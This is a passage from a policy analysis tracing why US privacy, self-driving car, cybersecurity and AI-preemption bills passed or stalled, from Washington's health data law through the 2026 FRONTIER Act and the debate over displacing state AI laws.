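The court ruling and the people it mobilized may explain the bill's passage better than the change of subject does. The state's announcement of the signing, reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Wash. Governor Signs Personal Health Data Protection Bill*, cited the ruling and neighboring states' laws. Slatter said the law would protect reproductive and gender-affirming care. The bill thus had the support of abortion-access supporters as well as longtime privacy campaigners. The Washington State Attorney General's Office also cited public support for protecting health data in *Recent poll showed supermajority support for laws*.

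Carlyle had also left the Senate by 2023. In earlier years the Senate had refused to let consumers sue, so changes in its membership and in the committee handling the bill could have mattered even without the court's ruling.

These events did not produce a general privacy law, however. GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation* reports that legislators have introduced a general bill every year since Carlyle's attempts and that none has passed. In 2023 the same legislature, after the same ruling, passed the health bill but not a general one. This suggests that the bill's subject mattered. A general privacy bill would have protected abortion patients too, but it would also have affected advertising and retail data that had little to do with the new threat.

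Focusing a bill on health data was not enough to secure consumers' right to sue. Nevada passed a similar health data law in 2023 without that right, and New York's governor vetoed a health data bill in 2025. Washington's law was most likely stronger because the ruling created an urgent demand for one kind of privacy, and sponsors wrote a bill to meet it. A health data bill introduced in 2021 might have run into the same dispute over lawsuits as Carlyle's bill.

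California is a partial parallel. Senator Wiener kept the subject of frontier AI but moved from liability to disclosure in SB 53, while SB 1119, on children's chatbots, included a private right of action. A narrower subject can make a strong remedy easier to accept because legislators can see whom it protects and opponents can cite fewer examples of harmless conduct it would punish. But a narrower bill leaves people harmed in other ways unprotected.

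### Still no general privacy law

Washington had not enacted a general privacy law by December 2026, although GeekWire counts more than 20 states that have adopted legislation based on Carlyle's model. Washington's latest bills have moved away from that model. Kloba's HB 1671, introduced in 2025, would have required companies to assess risky uses of data and made violations enforceable under the Consumer Protection Act, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1671* (2025).

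Retailers opposed the bill. The Washington Retail Association's *HB 1671* argued that it would encourage companies with data operations in Washington to move jobs elsewhere, because they would have to apply the rules to customers across the country. The Washington State Legislature's bill history shows that the bill went to the House Appropriations Committee in February 2025 and was still there when the next session opened in January 2026.

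Attorney General Nick Brown said in October 2026 that the state was "behind where we should be" on general privacy (Bracy, 2026, *Washington's attorney general reflects on state's privacy legislation and enforcement*). His office relies instead on laws for particular sectors, including the My Health My Data Act. Carlyle's bill would have given Washington residents the rights to see, correct and delete their information, which they still lack for data outside those sectors.

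## Congress: bills that keep failing and provisions carried by larger laws

Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law, although committee leaders have come close to agreement more than once. Sponsors of self-driving car bills have been trying to pass one since 2017. Other proposals failed as standalone bills but became law as part of a spending or infrastructure bill. Opponents of state AI laws have also tried attaching their proposals to larger bills, so far without success.

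### Three federal privacy bills

In June 2022, three of the four senior members of the committees responsible for privacy agreed on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. They were Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican; and Roger Wicker, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. Republicans accepted a private right of action, and Democrats accepted preemption of most state privacy laws.

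Each side limited what it gave up. The bill would have let people sue only after it had been in force for two years (four in the first version). They could not sue small businesses, and they could recover their losses but no fixed minimum sum. The bill would also have left some state laws in force, including the Illinois law on fingerprints and face scans. The House committee approved it 53 to 2 that July.

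Both opponents on the committee were California Democrats who did not want their state to lose its law or its power to pass stricter ones. The sponsors had agreed to let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law, but this did not satisfy the state's officials. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said the bill did not guarantee the protections Californians already had, and she never brought it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, thought enforcement was too weak, partly because companies could still use arbitration clauses to keep many customers out of court.

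Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers wrote the next version, the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. It would have let people sue without the two-year wait and overridden arbitration clauses in cases of serious harm. These changes met Cantwell's main demands, but House Republican leaders and Ted Cruz, who had succeeded Wicker as the Senate committee's senior Republican, objected to the right to sue. In June the sponsors removed the sections barring discriminatory uses of data and requiring companies to assess their algorithms. Civil rights groups then withdrew their support, and the Republican leaders remained opposed. McMorris Rodgers canceled a committee vote minutes before it was due to start, and she retired at the end of the year.

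House Republicans wrote the third bill, the SECURE Data Act, without Democrats. Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania, who led the group, wanted a bill that could win consensus among the committee's Republicans, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The bill has no private right of action and would displace all state laws related to its provisions.

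| | 2022 bill | 2024 bill | SECURE Data Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State privacy laws | Mostly displaced, with listed exceptions | Mostly displaced, with listed exceptions | Displaced wherever they relate to the bill's provisions |
| Private right of action | After two years, with limits | Without that delay, and with fewer arbitration barriers | None |
| Main supporters lost or never won | California Democrats, Cantwell | House Republican leaders, Cruz, civil rights groups | Committee Democrats |
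| Furthest recorded step | House committee approval, 53–2 | House subcommittee approval | House subcommittee hearing in June |

At the June hearing, the bill's supporters argued that the 22 existing state privacy laws confuse businesses and leave people in other states unprotected. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small companies were struggling with the differences between them, according to IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). Pallone replied that the bill would stop Maryland from protecting its residents against the sale of their sensitive information and end Californians' ability to have all data brokers delete their data in one step.

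Caitriona Fitzgerald of the privacy group EPIC said the bill was also weaker than its bipartisan predecessors on data minimization, the principle that companies should collect only what they need. The bill would let a company collect whatever was reasonably necessary for any purpose it disclosed in its privacy policy. Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack wanted companies to get clear permission before sharing data, and Cliff Bentz admitted that he often clicks "yes" without reading.

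These bills failed for different reasons, but all of them needed support from both parties to reach 60 votes in the Senate, whichever party controlled it. Most Republicans want preemption and oppose lawsuits, while most Democrats want the reverse. A compromise can win a committee's approval, as in 2022, and still fail because the Speaker or a committee chair refuses to schedule it. In 2024, the sponsors moved closer to Cantwell's position on lawsuits, which put them further from the leaders who controlled the House floor.

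Delay has also made agreement harder, since there are now more state laws to defend. Five states had general privacy laws when the House committee voted in 2022, compared with 22 by June 2026.

Narrowing the subject to children, as Washington State narrowed its bill to health, has helped only a little. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids' internet safety bill* (2026) described revisions meant to address Democrats' concerns about privacy and state laws. The House passed children's privacy and safety legislation in late June, but Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate* reported that key senators already opposed it because they thought it did too little to hold technology companies accountable.

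### Self-driving cars

The first self-driving car bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017, started with even broader support, and the House passed it by voice vote. Federal safety standards assume that a car has a human driver, so a manufacturer needs an exemption to sell one without a steering wheel or pedals. The exemption is limited to 2,500 vehicles a year, and the bill would have raised that limit in stages to 100,000. It would also have barred states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving systems, while leaving them in charge of licensing, registration and insurance.

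A similar Senate bill cleared committee without a recorded vote, then stalled when several Democrats placed holds on it because they thought it let companies put unproven vehicles on the road. They also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into arbitration. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, which strengthened the safety objection. Sponsors offered changes and tried to attach the bill to year-end legislation but ran out of time.

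Labor became a larger obstacle after that. The 2017 bills had left out heavy trucks, which kept the Teamsters from fighting them. In 2021, Senator John Thune of South Dakota tried to add self-driving provisions to other legislation, and unions and trial lawyers opposed him. Later House versions failed too.

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, led another attempt in 2026. His bill would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 to 90,000 and require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough to use. A House subcommittee took it up that February. Supporters hoped to include it in the next highway law, since the programs in the last one were due to expire on September 30.

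Companies have been able to wait because much of their business does not depend on the bill. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, needs no exemption because its cars keep their steering wheels. The lack of a law mostly hurts companies with unconventional designs, and it leaves the public without federal rules written for driving software.

### How a larger law carries a provision

A bill that has majority support but no floor time can often pass as part of a must-pass bill. A few people usually settle the must-pass bill's final text. Party leaders and senior members of the appropriations committees do this for spending bills. Senior members of the two armed services committees do it for the annual defense bill, and they normally ask other committees whether they object to provisions in their jurisdiction.

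The House then usually votes under a rule that allows no amendments. In the Senate, the majority leader can fill all the places for amendments so that nobody else can offer one. Each member gets one vote on the whole package, so a senator who dislikes a single provision in a spending bill can vote against it only by also voting against the money that keeps the government open.

The same procedure also helps opponents, because a party leader or committee chair can insist on removing a provision without a public vote while the text is still being negotiated. Attaching a bill to a larger one therefore helps most when the bill mainly lacks time for a vote of its own, and much less when one of the negotiators objects to it.

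A provision attached to a larger bill gets less scrutiny. Committees may have held hearings on an earlier version, but rarely on the final wording, and members may have only a few days to read thousands of pages. No recorded vote shows which members supported the provision. Defenders of the practice reply that many of these provisions have already been through committee, and that Congress would otherwise let many widely supported measures expire.

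### Cybersecurity information sharing

Sponsors of cybersecurity bills wanted companies to share technical signs of an attack with each other and the government. Companies were reluctant because sharing could expose them to lawsuits, so the bills offered legal protection. Privacy groups feared that companies would also hand over customers' messages and personal details, which intelligence agencies could use for other purposes.

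| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2012 | Information-sharing bill | Passed the House 248–168; White House threatened a veto |
| August and November 2012 | Broader bill with security standards for critical infrastructure | Failed two Senate cloture votes, 52–46 and 51–47 |
| April 2013 | Information-sharing bill again | Passed the House 288–127; second veto threat |
| July 2014 | New Senate bill | Cleared committee 12–3; no floor vote |
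| June 2015 | Senate bill as an amendment to the defense bill | Failed a cloture vote, 56–40 |
| October 2015 | Senate bill on its own | Passed 74–21 |
| December 2015 | Negotiated text in the year-end spending law | Enacted |

The security standards were the largest provision dropped. Business groups had opposed them as burdensome even after the sponsors made them voluntary, and the later bills focused on sharing information. The enacted law made the Department of Homeland Security, a civilian agency, the main channel for that information. It also required companies to remove personal details they knew were unrelated to a threat. President Obama, whose advisers had twice threatened vetoes, signed it.

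Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance made any information-sharing bill harder to pass. Two years later, the theft of millions of federal employees' records from the Office of Personnel Management gave supporters a new argument. Critics pointed out, however, that better sharing by private companies would not have secured the government's own files.

Both chambers had already passed versions of the bill by wide margins in 2015, so the spending law did not rescue an unpopular bill. It did replace the ordinary process for reconciling the two versions, which reduced scrutiny. Leaders published the 2,009-page spending bill on December 16, and Congress passed it two days later. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, complained that the final text had fewer oversight and reporting provisions than the version the Senate had debated, but senators could not vote separately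 to restore them.

The law was also set to expire on September 30, 2025. It lapsed for about six weeks during that autumn's government shutdown, and Congress then revived it through temporary extensions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a long renewal stalled partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. The AI draft described in that article would have renewed the law through fiscal 2035, so the law may again need a larger bill to get through Congress.

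### The drunk-driving technology mandate

The 2021 infrastructure law ordered NHTSA, the federal car safety agency, to require new passenger vehicles to detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit the car's operation. The system must work passively, without the driver blowing into a tube. It could monitor how the person drives, measure alcohol in the cabin air, or both.

Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, had introduced a bill for this in 2019 after a drunk driver killed a family of five from her state. Senators Tom Udall, a Democrat, and Rick Scott, a Republican, had a similar bill. Neither became law on its own. Supporters cited an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, that the technology could eventually save more than 9,000 lives a year. Ben Ray Luján, who had taken Udall's Senate seat, helped get the requirement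 into the infrastructure bill. Members who wanted money for roads and bridges had little reason to vote against that bill over one section.

Congress had still left the hardest decisions to NHTSA, which had to choose a technology and decide how accurate it must be. Even a system that wrongly stopped the driver on only one sober trip in a thousand would produce 1,000 false alarms in every million sober trips. Some of those drivers might be trying to reach a hospital. Critics also ask who could see the data, and some call the device a government "kill switch", although the law does not give officials a way to turn off a car remotely.

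NHTSA asked for public comment at the end of 2023 and missed its November 2024 deadline for a final rule. By early 2026 it had not proposed one. The law lets the Secretary of Transportation extend the deadline by up to three years if a standard would not yet be practicable, so the mandate may be delayed as the rear-visibility rule was.

Opponents eventually got a separate vote on the mandate, which they had not had when it passed as part of the infrastructure bill. In 2023, Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, proposed to cut off its funding and lost 201 to 229. He tried again in January 2026 and lost 164 to 268. The larger bill had therefore carried a provision that most House members were willing to defend. Including the mandate in that bill got it past a crowded calendar but could not settle whether the technology was ready.

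### The moratorium the Senate removed

Opponents of state AI laws have also tried several times to pass a proposal that failed. Besides the usual complaint that state rules differ, they argue that AI models cross state lines and that delay would help China. State officials and safety groups answer that Congress has passed no rules of its own to replace the state ones.

The first major attempt was a section of President Trump's 2025 budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI for ten years. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 that May. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the section and would have voted no if she had.

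Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. But reconciliation bars provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to their purpose. Cruz, by then the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband-related funding would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents argued that the wording also put much larger broadband grants at risk.

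Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's safety and people's likenesses, but only if those laws did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety advocates feared that companies would use that phrase to challenge the exempted laws. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day.

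Reconciliation also hurt the ban by letting senators offer unlimited amendments before the final vote, so opponents could force a vote on the ban separately from the tax cuts. On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost. But they could not find 50 votes for the weakened version.

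### The defense bill and the executive order

That November, Republican leaders looked for a bill that could carry preemption without such a vote. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that they were again circulating preemption language, this time aiming to put it in the annual defense bill. Trump publicly urged them on.

The defense bill shields its contents from amendments, but it needs Democratic votes in the Senate and the consent of several committee leaders. Trying to pass preemption through this bill removed the risk of a lopsided public defeat but added no support. Negotiators never published an agreed text, and in December they left preemption out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quoted Thune, now the majority leader, calling it "controversial" and saying that "both sides are kind of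 dug in", and described a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told other agencies to identify burdensome state AI laws and consider withholding some federal money from the states that had them. An order cannot by itself preempt a state law, so this one also directed the White House science office to recommend legislation displacing state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, as *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) explains.

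The White House published recommendations in March 2026 that would have kept some state laws, including those protecting children. Blackburn released her own draft that month, which combined preemption with rules on child safety and AI companies' liability.

### From a ban to a trade

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that he spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had convinced her that a federal law was needed. In June 2026 the two published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It offered federal duties in return for preemption, much as the 2016 chemical law had.

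The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) said it would raise the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, from $15 million to $100 million. In exchange, the draft would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people and companies used the models.

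Bullock, a legal researcher, thought this draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed but opposed passing it as written. He argued that a federal agency could do things a state could not. Under the Illinois law, for example, developers choose and pay their own auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. The draft would have let a federal agency license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses. But a developer that hired an auditor but ignored its advice might have faced no penalty.

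Bullock's main objection was to the breadth of the preemption. Courts have often judged a state law by its practical effect when applying similar federal provisions. In one case, the Supreme Court held that a California ban on selling certain meat in effect regulated slaughterhouses in a way federal law did not allow. By the same reasoning, a state rule on using chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by training its model differently. Bullock expected the draft to displace Texas and Colorado laws as well as the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and he was unsure about state laws on children's chatbots. He was more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when the risks might be clearer.

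Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing state laws into a federal ceiling. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry and labor groups too. The two sponsors came from different parties, but neither sponsor had the backing of party leaders.

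Obernolte and Trahan dropped the draft's sections on education and the workforce and narrowed its preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also preferred the narrower preemption.

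ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* acknowledged progress but objected that state laws would lose force at once, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to build. ARI also feared that loose drafting could displace laws protecting patients and consumers, and said the preemption no longer had an end date. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described a three-year limit in September.

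If ARI is right about the end date, the sponsors gave up a time limit to win support on the bill's scope. That may be a reasonable exchange if the bill overrides state rules only where it sets federal ones. But without an end date, states would have to rely on Congress to keep the rules current.

| Attempt | State laws affected | Offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | No federal safety rules | Passed the House |
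| Senate budget bill, June 2025 | Similar laws in states taking new federal money; cut to five years in the Blackburn deal | Money, then exemptions | Removed 99–1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | No agreed text | Unsettled | Left out |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and a larger federal office | Revised |
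| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Mainly laws on catastrophic risk | Safety frameworks, audits and a power to halt deployment | Sent to House committees |

### Why the trade has not passed

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced. In September, Roll Call found that no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, praised Trahan's work, but some Democrats and safety groups still disliked the preemption of state laws. Cantwell said she would oppose displacing them if the federal standard was too weak, and she wanted independent testing.

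Republican leaders had the opposite objection to the bill. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail needed was a strong president. Trump had asked for preemption without accepting much federal regulation in return, but most of the Democrats whose votes he needed wanted regulation first.

Thune was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a separate bill that built on one they had got through committee in the previous Congress. They had not released its text by mid-September. Cruz was also involved and hoped to hold a committee vote, but wasn't sure of a bipartisan agreement. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill certainly couldn't pass before the November elections and probably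 couldn't pass in the session after them. He planned to seek unanimous consent for a short bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their own models.

Bullock disagrees with supporters of state laws who think waiting is safe because the states can keep legislating. On June 12, the Commerce Department's use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model from the public, and he expects more improvised decisions like this if Congress sets no procedure. His argument is strongest for national security, where states have little expertise or authority. It is a weaker reason to accept broad preemption, since Congress could create a federal program and leave state laws in place.

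Congress had enacted none of these preemption proposals by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which should improve the prospects for stronger federal duties and make a ban on state laws without such duties very unlikely. They will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto what they pass. Preemption is the most valuable thing they can offer in exchange for those votes and his signature.
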